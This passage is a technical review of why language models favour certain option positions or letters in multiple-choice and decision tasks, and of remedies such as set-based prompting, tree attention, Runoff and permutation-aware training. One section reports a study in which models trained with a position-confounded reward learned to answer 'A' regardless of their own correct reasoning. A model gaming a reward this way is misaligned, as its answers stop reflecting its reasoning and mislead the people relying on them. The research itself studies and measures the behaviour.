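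Some of this gap may reflect the dataset more than the model's knowledge. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, and a probe trained on BBQ can learn that frequency. The probe chose "undetermined" 38% to 51% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B chose it 13% to 27% of the time. Probes also transferred poorly between most datasets, which is evidence against a single general signal for the correct answer.

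Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, uses the answer-key probe to adjust the model's hidden state. It makes the smallest change that gives the second probe the same scores as the answer-key probe, and the model then answers normally. On TruthfulQA, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%, compared with 85.8% for the answer-key probe. KAPPA had little effect on exam questions such as MMLU's, where the probe was not much more accurate than the model.

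A probe trained on hidden states can rank answers better than output probabilities do, even when a question comes with no answer options. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models 1,700 open questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each and trained a probe to rank them. They measured how often a correct answer ranked above a wrong one. The probe beat the best ranking based on output probabilities by a relative 40% on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

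These questions had no letters or positions, so selection bias can't explain the gap. A probe that is more accurate than the letters a model chooses on a multiple-choice test may likewise be correcting other errors. Showing that the probe removes selection bias requires measuring its flip rate as well as its accuracy.

### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have repeated these experiments on current models. The newest models in *Listening to the Wise Few* are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, and contrast-consistent ranking has mainly been used on models from 2023 or earlier.

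The closest replications come from search, where a model ranks passages by their relevance to a question. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) scores a passage by adding up a head's attention from each of the question's tokens to the passage, then averaging over the question's tokens. Unlike the QK-score, this score uses attention after rotation.

*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selected 16 such heads in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Llama-3.2-3B. Compared with the original search system, ranking with selected heads raised the share of relevant passages in the top three from 82.9% to 89.9% on HotpotQA and from 58.6% to 82.8% on questions about long conversations. *Re³Rank* (2026) found that two of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads were enough and that using 16 made the ranking worse. Both heads are also among the 16 that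 the earlier study selected in a version of the same model, which suggests that the role of such heads is stable.

Passages have no letter labels for a model to confuse, so this is stronger evidence for ranking by attention heads than for using the method to reduce selection bias. Answers may also be harder to read from hidden states when the list is longer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL identified which candidates belonged to the correct set much better when there were four candidates than when there were more.

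## Making option order invisible to the model

A developer with access to the model can change how it processes the options, so that it computes the same hidden states whatever order they come in. The answer then provably cannot depend on the order. Steering, pruning and probing instead let the model process the options as an ordered list, then try to undo the effect of the order.

### How order gets in

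*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to attention. Feed-forward layers and the calculations that produce queries, keys and values process a token the same way wherever it appears. Attention introduces order through the causal mask and position encodings.

The causal mask keeps tokens from attending to later ones. In the list "zinc, mercury", the hidden state for "mercury" can therefore depend on "zinc", but not the reverse. Swapping the two changes both hidden states, although the options are the same. Position codes also make attention depend partly on the distance between tokens. These codes are usually rotations of queries and keys, which the QK-score leaves out.

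The causal mask and rotary position codes may favour opposite ends of the input. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared ordinary processing with a version in which the documents could not attend to each other. Based on the difference, they suggest that the mask favours early content and the position codes favour content near the end. The relative strength of the two effects could vary between models, which would help explain why models don't all prefer the same end of a list.

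### Set-based prompting

In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) removed both effects with set-based prompting, which restarts the position numbering at each option and blocks attention between options. For the text after the options, the numbering continues from the end of the longest option, and that text can attend to all of them.

The table shows this for a short prompt with two options, "pure zinc" and "cold liquid mercury", counting each word as one token. Every token also attends to itself.

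| Token | Usual position | Usually attends to | Set-based position | Set-based: attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal: | 1 | nothing else | 1 | nothing else |
| pure | 2 | Metal: | 2 | Metal: |
| zinc | 3 | Metal:, pure | 3 | Metal:, pure |
| cold | 4 | Metal:, pure, zinc | 2 | Metal: |
| liquid | 5 | Metal:, pure, zinc, cold | 3 | Metal:, cold |
| mercury | 6 | all five earlier tokens | 4 | Metal:, cold, liquid |
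| Answer: | 7 | all six earlier tokens | 5 | all six earlier tokens |

If the two options trade places, every entry in the last two columns stays the same. The proof of order-independence rests on this. Leaving out some details, attention computes the following for token i:

output_i = Σ_j M_ij α_ij W (x_j + p_ij).

Here x_j is the hidden state of token j, p_ij is its position code, α_ij is the attention weight and W is a matrix of model weights. M_ij is 1 if token i may attend to token j and 0 otherwise. Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change its value, so option order can affect the result only through M and p. In set-based prompting, M depends on whether two tokens belong to the same option, and p depends on the restarted positions, so neither changes when the options are reordered. Therefore, the hidden states at each layer and the final answer don't depend on option order.

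Labeling the options with letters would reveal their order to the model, because the first option is always "A". McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore put each option in quotation marks without a label and counted the option whose text had the highest probability under the model as its answer. Numbering the options raised accuracy but removed the guarantee that their order would not affect the answer.

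Set-based prompting was tested on GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models without any retraining. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy fell within the range set by running each model normally with the options in their original order and in reverse, except for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MMLU, the comparison covered all 24 option orders. Set-based prompting did at least as well as a typical order for the Llama 2 models, but only about as well as the worst order for the Llama 3 models.

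McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses: the model does less computation, an option's hidden state can no longer take the other options into account, and the input is unlike anything in training. Fine-tuning can test the third. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in the set-based format. On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model got more questions right than the original model did, even when the original was credited with every question it got right in at least one of two option orders. It also beat a model fine-tuned on ordinary prompts when both answered in the set-based format. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar format. The gain appeared only with a training objective that pushes the right answer's score above the scores of the wrong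 answers, and standard training lowered accuracy.

### Letting options see each other

PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to the mask by letting every option attend to every other option in both directions. It keeps causal attention only within each option, where word order matters. As a result, no option has the advantage of attending to more of the list than the others.

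The options still need positions, because the model has learned to expect them. PINE assigns these by importance. For two options D1 and D2, it adds up the attention that the tokens of D1 would pay to the tokens of D2 if there were no position codes, and divides by the length of D2:

importance(D1, D2) = (1/|D2|) Σ_(i in D1) Σ_(j in D2) softmax(q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the size of the vectors. When D1 is reading, PINE treats D1 as the last option in the list and places the others before it, with the most important one closest. If D1 gives D2 an importance of 0.3 and D3 an importance of 0.1, it reads the list as D3, D2, D1. D2 makes its own ranking, and so does each token after the options. PINE repeats this in every layer and attention head. Since the ranking uses nothing from the original order, the output does not depend on it either.

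Because of this sorting, Wang and colleagues' unoptimised version of PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing when a model compared two replies, and about eight times as long with 20 documents. In the document test with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PINE's accuracy was 1.2 points above the average for ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. Methods that blocked attention between documents did much worse in the same test. Wang and colleagues also report gains from PINE when models judge other models' answers.

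PINE's guarantee depends on exact arithmetic. A rounding difference could swap the ranks of two options with nearly equal importance, which may be why later researchers have said that methods that reassign positions are still somewhat sensitive to order.

### Decision models

Most recent work on these methods concerns decision models, which return a probability for each listed option in one forward pass. TypeSafe AI released the first widely used one, Jev, in early access on September 15, 2026. It can choose among named options or score an input against a rubric. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a customer-support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible. OpenAI offers a similar service, the Decisions API, and many open versions exist, including Kev, Jeva, Laya and Mammoth. Software acts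 on these models' choices directly, so often nobody sees the options or notices their order.

Decision models differ in how they turn hidden states into probabilities. Some read the probabilities of answer letters, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Others have a scoring head, a small component that replaces the usual output layer. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, built one that compares two hidden states. One is the state h_r at a read-out token after the list, and the other is the state h_a at the end of option a:

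p(a) = softmax_a( τ cos(W_q h_r, W_k h_a) ).

The matrices W_q and W_k and the scale τ are learned in training. The cosine is 1 when the two transformed vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose τ is 10 and three options have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their scores are 8, 6 and 1, and their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.1%.

This head uses no letters, so it has no label bias and cannot match the right option to the wrong letter. It can still have position bias, because h_a and h_r come from a model that processed the options in order. Liu and colleagues trained a model with this head on 891,107 examples in which the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position. The model still gave different answers to two orderings of the same question's options 12.7% of the time.

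Training for decisions seems to make models less sensitive to option order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks with images in *MM-SystemOneBias*. Reordering the options changed an average of 10.6% of answers for eight decision models, compared with 21.4% for five general-purpose models. Jev changed 8.2% of its answers. In six of seven cases, a decision model changed fewer answers than the general-purpose model it was built from.

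### How much accuracy depends on order

Liu and colleagues measured how sensitive ten decision models were to option order. They asked each question with K options in K different orders, with every option appearing once in every position. They compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in every order. On MMLU-Pro, that share was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy, depending on the model.

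The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro and on CLINC150, where the model has to identify which of 151 possible requests a user is making. The disagreement columns show how often a model gave different answers to the same question when the options were in a different order. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average accuracy | Right in every order | Disagreement | CLINC150: average accuracy | Right in every order | Disagreement |
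|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3-mini 4.5B | 56.5 | 45.4 | 16.2 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 1.9 |
| Elephant 9B | 67.1 | 55.5 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 88.5 | 2.0 |
| Mammoth 27B | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.4 | 95.6 | 93.0 | 1.1 |
| Jev | 81.3 | 69.8 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 56.2 | 35.1 | 37.9 | 85.6 | 37.8 | 13.5 |

Longer lists of options made the models less reliable. With four options from CLINC150, OpenAI's API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when it had to be right in every order tested, but with all 151 it kept only 44.2%. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because a model with 151 options had to be right in 151 orders instead of 4. The chance that its answers differed between two given orders was only 13.5%.

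A test with a single shuffle avoids this problem and still shows that order matters more in longer lists. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options once per question and counted the answers that changed. When they increased the number of options from 2 to 20 on a set of banking requests, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed rose from 4.7% to 17.0%.

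Errors also add up when a task takes several decisions. Liu and colleagues used 190 web tasks with at least five steps, such as choosing which button to click next. When Mammoth had to be right in every order, it kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth, where eight of the ten models kept less than half. By the tenth step, nine of the models were more likely than not to take a different path when the order changed. At each step, the prompt showed the correct earlier actions, whatever the model had chosen, so these figures show how separate errors accumulate, but not what happens when a wrong click leads to an unfamiliar page.

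### Eight remedies on one model

Liu and colleagues then applied eight remedies to a model they had built from Qwen3-1.7B. One remedy, tree attention, uses the same mask and positions as set-based prompting. It is named for the shape of the input, with the question as the trunk and each option as a separate branch. The read-out token attends to the question and to every branch.

The table gives averages over seven datasets. The gap is average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every option order. The last two columns show how many questions one graphics card could answer per second. Methods with no speed listed need one pass per question, like the unmodified model.

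| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Disagreement between two orders (%) | Speed, MMLU-Pro | Speed, 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 41.8 | 29.7 |
| PriDe, applied to positions | 67.9 | 12.5 | 13.0 | – | – |
| Separate temperature for each position | 68.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 | – | – |
| Training twice on reshuffled options | 68.6 | 9.8 | 11.6 | – | – |
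| Averaging 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Shortlist, then all rotations | 68.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Encoding each option separately | 60.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 29.4 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 29.4 |

The eighth remedy, averaging over all rotations, needs too many passes to test on the longest lists. On MMLU-Pro, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders. Rotating a list keeps most neighbouring options together, which may preserve some of the effect of the original order.

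Prior correction with PriDe did not help, which is consistent with its small effect on the flip rate in ordinary language models. PriDe applies the same correction to every question, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of order varies by question. Their estimates of the prior were probably also noisy on the smaller datasets.

Tree attention removed the dependence on order with little loss of accuracy. Without retraining, it lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with it from the start, accuracy matched that of the unmodified model, but each training step took about 20% longer. On the three datasets unrelated to the training data, the trained version was 0.5 points less accurate, which was not a statistically significant difference. It was also slower on single questions about long documents, typically taking 598 milliseconds to respond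 instead of 413.

The zeros in the table are approximate. With the low-precision arithmetic that these models normally use, moving an option can change how the hardware rounds a sum. This changed the tree-attention model's answer in at most 0.06% of comparisons, and never at higher precision.

A model can also be accurate enough to make up for its order sensitivity. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention, which averaged 74.3% accuracy regardless of option order. The slightly larger d3-mini, which reads its options in sequence, averaged 78.9% and was right in every order on 72.7% of questions. The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree attention.

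### What an option needs to see

Separate encoding and tree attention both prevent options from attending to each other, but separate encoding lost 7.4 points of accuracy, while tree attention lost almost none. Unlike tree attention, separate encoding also prevents options from attending to the question. The model encodes each option alone as a vector, then compares it with a vector for the question. Developers can compute the option vectors once and reuse them, but each vector can reflect only what the option usually means.

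On 205 questions containing a negation, separate encoding scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model and 68.1% for tree attention. Asked which item does not belong in the family of electromagnetic waves, it chose X-rays instead of the correct answer, sound. It seems to have matched the options to the topic and missed the word "not". It also confused similar requests, classifying "check if alarm is set for six am" as a request to set an alarm. It did well when the topic was enough to identify the answer, scoring 90.6% on a set of banking requests, compared with 88.9% for the unmodified model.

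Preventing options from attending to one another should matter most when an option's meaning depends on the others, as with "none of the above" or the better of two close answers. Under tree attention, the read-out token attends to all the options and can still compare them, but each option's hidden state is the same whatever the alternatives are. The small losses in Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that this comparison is enough for most short options, though the larger losses in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the model had to write an answer from several documents, suggest that it isn't enough for every task.

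A model can also encode the options separately and then compare them. *Maya a1* examines Laya, a decision model with two extra layers in which the options' hidden states attend to each other without position codes. Laya's developers had written a parallel layout that isolates the options in the main part of the model, but they had not used it in any released version. The released model changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the order of the options changed. Fine-tuning with shuffled options reduced this rate to 7.2%. Using the parallel layout with the same training data reduced it to 0.5%, and accuracy barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.0%. A language model wrote and checked the test questions, so these accuracies measure agreement with that language model.

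### Runoff

Changing the attention mask requires control of the model's code and weights. Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial services. It first evaluates each option alone and then compares the best ones side by side.

In the first step, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each option, without seeing the others. The option's score is

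f(o) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π(o). Suppose the question asks which metal is liquid at room temperature and the scores are 4 for mercury, 3 for gallium, −2 for zinc, −3 for iron and −4 for copper. Mercury then gets 72.9%, gallium 26.8% and zinc 0.2%, with less for the other two.

Next, Runoff keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. Mercury and gallium already hold 99.7%, so zinc joins them only to reach the minimum. In the last step, the model chooses among the three in every rotation of their ranking:

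- mercury, gallium, zinc
- gallium, zinc, mercury
- zinc, mercury, gallium

Runoff averages the log-probabilities from these lists and picks the option with the highest average. The procedure never uses the original order, so shuffling the options doesn't change any request to the model.

A model can give the same answer whatever order the options arrive in and still have position bias. Sorting the options alphabetically first would make any model's answers independent of the original order, but a model that prefers the first option would then favour answers early in the alphabet. Runoff deals with this by rotating the shortlisted options so that each appears in every position once. When Huang and colleagues used only the first rotation, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.3%, probably because the top-ranked option always came first.

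The table compares Runoff with a single list and with averaging over all rotations of the full list. The first column shows the share of answers that changed after one shuffle, averaged over two models and five datasets. The second column shows average accuracy on the two datasets with 20 options.

| Method | Answers changed (%) | Accuracy, 20 options (%) | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B (%) | MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B (%) |
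|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | 18.6 | 73.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 |
| All rotations | 9.3 | 74.5 | 53.1 | 60.1 |
| Runoff | 0.0 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Averaging over rotations left some dependence on order because a shuffled list has different rotations. Runoff was nearly as accurate with 20 options but did worse on MMLU-Pro, where many questions require reasoning. On such questions, the first step more often dropped the correct answer, which the second step could not recover. Judging options alone is also weak as a complete method, averaging 63.3% accuracy.

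Removing unlikely options saves time and also removes one source of sensitivity to option order. On questions with 20 options, Huang and colleagues found that moving only the 17 that Qwen3-8B had ranked lowest changed 15.3% of its answers, while moving only the top three changed 14.0%. Options that the model would almost never choose can therefore affect its choice among the others. The model's confidence when reading the full list was a poor indicator of this sensitivity. When the first step showed it to be unsure, shuffling the options changed over a third of its answers, but its top probability on the full list still averaged about 93%.

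On commercial models, Runoff lowered the share of changed answers from 13.2% to zero for GPT-6 Luna and from 5.3% to 0.9% for Jev. Jev's remaining changes occurred because it can return different probabilities for identical requests. Huang and colleagues also used Runoff in an agent that operates a computer. Using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent completed 27 of 316 tasks with Runoff and 21 without it, a gain too small to settle whether Runoff makes agents more capable.

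Runoff's running time depends on the length of the shortlist. With Qwen3-8B, the shortlist averaged 3.5 options, and a banking question with 20 options took 77 milliseconds, compared with 308 for averaging over all rotations. Liu and colleagues used the same settings with their smaller model, and the shortlist averaged 3.8 of 4 options on MMLU and about 97 of 151 on CLINC150. Their model may have been poor at judging each option in isolation because it was trained mainly to choose from lists. With so little filtering, Runoff answered fewer than 0.5 CLINC150 questions per second, while tree attention answered 29.

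## Training a model to ignore order and labels

A developer can train a model to give the same answer whatever order the options are in, without changing its attention mask. But training can also create a new selection bias.

### How training can create the bias

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option questions and made two versions of the set. They spread the correct answers over the four letters in one version and deliberately put every correct answer at A in the other.

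They trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on each version with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt and scores each reply with a reward. It then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward depended only on the chosen letter and the format of the reply, so on the second version a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always answering "A".

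The test used 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. After training on the shuffled set, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% and chose "A" 33% of the time. After training on the all-A set, it scored 26% and chose "A" 99% of the time. "A" was always first, so the preference for "A" could be a label bias or a position bias.

The models could often still do the mathematics. In one question, the biased Qwen2.5-3B worked out that one juice box costs $11 and another $9, a difference of $2. Option D was 2, but the model answered "A", which was 3.

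Mishra and colleagues measured this gap between reasoning and answer in two ways. They counted replies in which the last number in the reasoning is correct but the chosen option is wrong, and they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. Each cell gives the first measure, then the second, as a percentage of test questions.

| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with every answer at A | After 200 more steps on shuffled answers |
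|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, and the paper doesn't explain why. The number check is more conservative, since the judge reported a gap in 11% of replies even for a model trained on shuffled answers. The training schedule may also have widened the gap. The models first learned to give a letter alone, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason first. They may have learned to answer "A" before reasoning could influence the answer.

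Further training on shuffled answers repaired Qwen2.5-3B on the mathematics questions but only partly repaired the 1.5B model. The bias also spread to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions, the three biased 1.5B models chose "A" 72% to 80% of the time, and two of them still chose it about 84% of the time after the further training. A developer who tested only the training task could miss this bias.

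A milder gap between reasoning and answer can appear without any planted pattern. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary GRPO to questions about images and videos. The share of replies whose answer matched their reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 82.3% to 79.7% on another. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that models that quickly reached full reward gave correct answers with reasoning that did not support them.

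### Symbol-binding fine-tuning

An earlier attempt to remove the bias used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on MMLU to output only the correct letter. They then moved every correct answer to A, then to B, and so on, and measured how much accuracy changed each time. The average size of the change, their measure of bias, was 7.7 points for the 7B model and 3.8 for the 13B model.

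They suspect that the training data caused the bias, because MMLU's correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters, from 22.2% at A to 26.9% at C. But this imbalance doesn't explain which letter a model prefers, since the 7B model did best when the correct answers were at A, the rarest letter.

Xue and colleagues first tried to reduce the bias by training on the letter and the content together, so that the target became "B: mercury" instead of "B". The bias score fell to 4.7 for the 7B model but rose to 5.6 for the 13B model. They think that models rely mainly on the label and that the content only helps them interpret it. The training loss may also have given less weight to the choice of letter, because it averages over every token in the target. Once the letter is given, the model can copy the content from the prompt without having learned to choose better.

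They therefore added a term that depends only on p, the probability of the correct letter:

extra loss = 0.1 × (1 − p)² × (−log p).

This adds 0.19 when p is 0.1 and almost nothing when p is 0.9, so it mostly affects letters the model is unsure of. The bias scores fell to 3.0 and 3.1.

The final version, point-wise intelligent feedback (PIF), adds negative examples. Each one joins the content of a wrong option to a random letter, such as "D: iron". The model incurs a loss if the average log-probability of this text is above a small threshold, log λ:

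negative loss = max(0, average log-probability − log λ).

The bias scores fell only slightly further, to 2.7 and 3.0, while accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.3 points. The negative examples also depended on the previous step. When Xue and colleagues skipped that step and added the examples while training the original 7B model, its bias score was 7.9, no better than with letters alone.

A simpler method, adding a shuffled copy of each training question, worked about as well. It gave the 7B model the same bias score as PIF, 2.7, with accuracy 0.7 points lower.

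### Comparing replies across orders

Training on shuffled copies still treats each copy as a separate question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* introduces PA-GRPO, which scores all the orders it uses for a question together. For each four-option question, it uses the four rotations of the options and the reverse of the original order. It samples eight replies to each of these five orders, which makes a permutation group of 40 replies.

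Each reply gets +1 if its content is correct and −1 if not. It also gets a consistency reward of +1 if its content is the most common choice in the whole group, and −1 otherwise. If two contents tie for first place, every reply gets −1. With small rewards for length and format left out, the total is

r = r_correct + λ r_consistent,

where λ is normally 1. The advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages a reply, is

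advantage = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the permutation group. Ordinary GRPO calculates them separately for each order.

Suppose a model answers the question about the liquid metal three times with the options in each of two orders. In the first order, mercury is at A. In the second, zinc is at A and mercury is at B.

| Order | Replies | Content | Correct | Consistent | Total reward | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, PA-GRPO |
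|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "A" three times | mercury | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Second | "A" twice | zinc | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Second | "B" once | mercury | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.41 | +0.71 |

The last column is calculated from the mean (0.67) and standard deviation (1.89) of the six rewards. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the first order, because all three replies to that order earn the same reward.

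The difference is greatest for a very biased model. If all six replies were "A", ordinary GRPO would give every reply an advantage of zero, so the model would not change. In PA-GRPO, mercury and zinc would tie, so the rewards would be 0 for mercury and −2 for zinc, giving advantages of +1 and −1. The model could then learn that "A" is right in one order and wrong in the other.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

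The researchers trained three models on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered differently when the answer options were reordered. Each cell gives accuracy, then consistency, both in percent. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer across all 24 orders of the options.

| Model, benchmark | Unmodified | PIF | Ordinary GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0 / 82.5 | 73.3 / 83.0 | 89.0 / 92.1 | 89.3 / 92.9 |
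| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3 / 40.0 | 29.1 / 49.7 | 29.5 / 55.6 | 32.1 / 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 54.2 / 68.9 | 56.9 / 69.1 | 67.3 / 77.9 | 67.9 / 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 / 94.7 | 92.2 / 95.4 | 94.6 / 97.2 | 95.0 / 97.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 32.5 / 48.2 | 32.7 / 68.7 | 40.4 / 63.2 | 42.3 / 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, TinyMMLU | 67.4 / 79.6 | 75.1 / 81.4 | 56.6 / 83.7 | 73.2 / 88.6 |
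| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 94.5 / 97.2 | 96.1 / 97.6 | 95.3 / 98.1 | 96.0 / 98.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4 / 59.9 | 52.1 / 72.8 | 53.2 / 74.3 | 54.1 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5 / 86.0 | 84.3 / 92.0 | 85.2 / 91.4 | 86.8 / 91.8 |

The 56.6% for Qwen3-8B under ordinary GRPO must be an error. The paper also reports that this model's most common answer was right on 76% of the questions, and at that consistency this requires an accuracy of at least 59.7%.

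PA-GRPO was the most consistent method in eight of the nine rows, but ordinary GRPO on the same reordered questions produced most of the improvement. On TinyMMLU, for example, ordinary GRPO accounted for 9 of the 13 points Llama gained in consistency. Adding only the consistency reward to ordinary GRPO raised Llama's consistency on that benchmark from 77.9% to 78.8%, and adding only the shared average raised it to 79.4%. Adding both raised it to 81.9%.

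Some of the gain over the unmodified model comes from reasoning, because the unmodified Llama answered directly while the version trained with PA-GRPO reasoned first. When the unmodified model also reasoned, its consistency rose to 74.3% on TinyMMLU and 53.9% on GPQA, which left PA-GRPO only 3.3 points ahead on GPQA. Training also helped without reasoning. When the trained model answered directly, its consistency was 77.9% on TinyMMLU and 54.1% on GPQA.

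### Training without an answer key

Guda and colleagues train with the Permutation Bias Metric (PBM), which, unlike PA-GRPO, doesn't require the correct answers. PBM is the variance of each option's probability across orders. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of additions to its weight matrices, called an adapter. Each addition has rank 1, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

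The loss measures variation in the logarithms of the probabilities and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

loss = variation across orders + 0.1 × entropy.

The entropy term is included because a model that is equally unsure about every option gets a perfect score on PBM. With four options, the entropy of such an answer is 1.39, compared with 0.17 for an answer that gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. The term therefore favours confident answers, but no part of the loss depends on whether the answer is correct.

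Computing the loss requires up to 24 orders of each question. To save work, Guda and colleagues use a cache that also speeds up averaging over orders at test time. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values for the question don't depend on the options that follow it. The model can compute them once and reuse them for every order. With k orders, Q question tokens and O option tokens, the share of tokens saved is

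(k − 1) Q / [k (Q + O)].

For 24 orders, 60 question tokens and 40 option tokens, the calculated token saving is 57.5%. The paper's results table shows savings of 36% to 55% in tokens and 84% to 95% in time, although its text elsewhere gives token savings of over 90%. Averaging over orders raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions, from 48.9% to 83.7%.

The adapter needs only one pass per question. Across three models and four datasets, it lowered PBM by an average of 59% and raised accuracy by a relative 20%. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy to 95.1% on QASC but lowered it from 37.0% to 32.1% on the medical questions of MedMCQA. On MedMCQA, PBM fell to 0.0000, yet 21% of the answers still changed when the options came in reverse order. Both can be true only if the leading options on those questions had almost equal probabilities, which the entropy term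 was meant to prevent.

Guda and colleagues also say that the adapters generally transfer to datasets they were not trained on, but their detailed results are much more mixed. The table shows values before and after adding an adapter trained on another dataset. "Changed" is the percentage of answers that changed when the options were reversed. TeleQnA contains questions about telecommunications.

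| Model, training set → test set | PBM | Changed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, TeleQnA → ARC-Challenge | 0.0091 → 0.0010 | 51.7 → 54.2 | 51.8 → 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TeleQnA → MedMCQA | 0.0167 → 0.0004 | 81.3 → 90.1 | 37.0 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TeleQnA → QASC | 0.0046 → 0.0012 | 65.4 → 99.5 | 48.9 → 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC-Challenge → QASC | 0.0110 → 0.0214 | 20.6 → 82.9 | 89.5 → 30.1 |
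| Phi-2, TeleQnA → QASC | 0.0314 → 0.0073 | 96.8 → 9.5 | 15.8 → 85.4 |

In the third row, PBM fell by almost three quarters, while accuracy dropped to near the 12.5% expected from guessing. According to the paper's summary, this Llama adapter raised accuracy on other datasets by an average of 28%, but in the detailed results accuracy fell on all three. Only the Phi-2 row supports the transfer claim, and Phi-2's starting accuracy on QASC is uncertain because another table in the paper lists it as 63.0%.

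### Whether a wrong answer can satisfy the reward

A consistency reward can encourage a model to choose a wrong answer. In PA-GRPO, if the correct answer is mercury but most replies in a group choose zinc, each zinc reply receives −1 + λ and each mercury reply receives 1 − λ. At the default λ of 1, both receive zero, so training does not favour the correct answer. At λ = 2, zinc replies receive +1 and mercury replies −1, so training favours the wrong answer. λ must be below 1 for training to always favour the correct answer.

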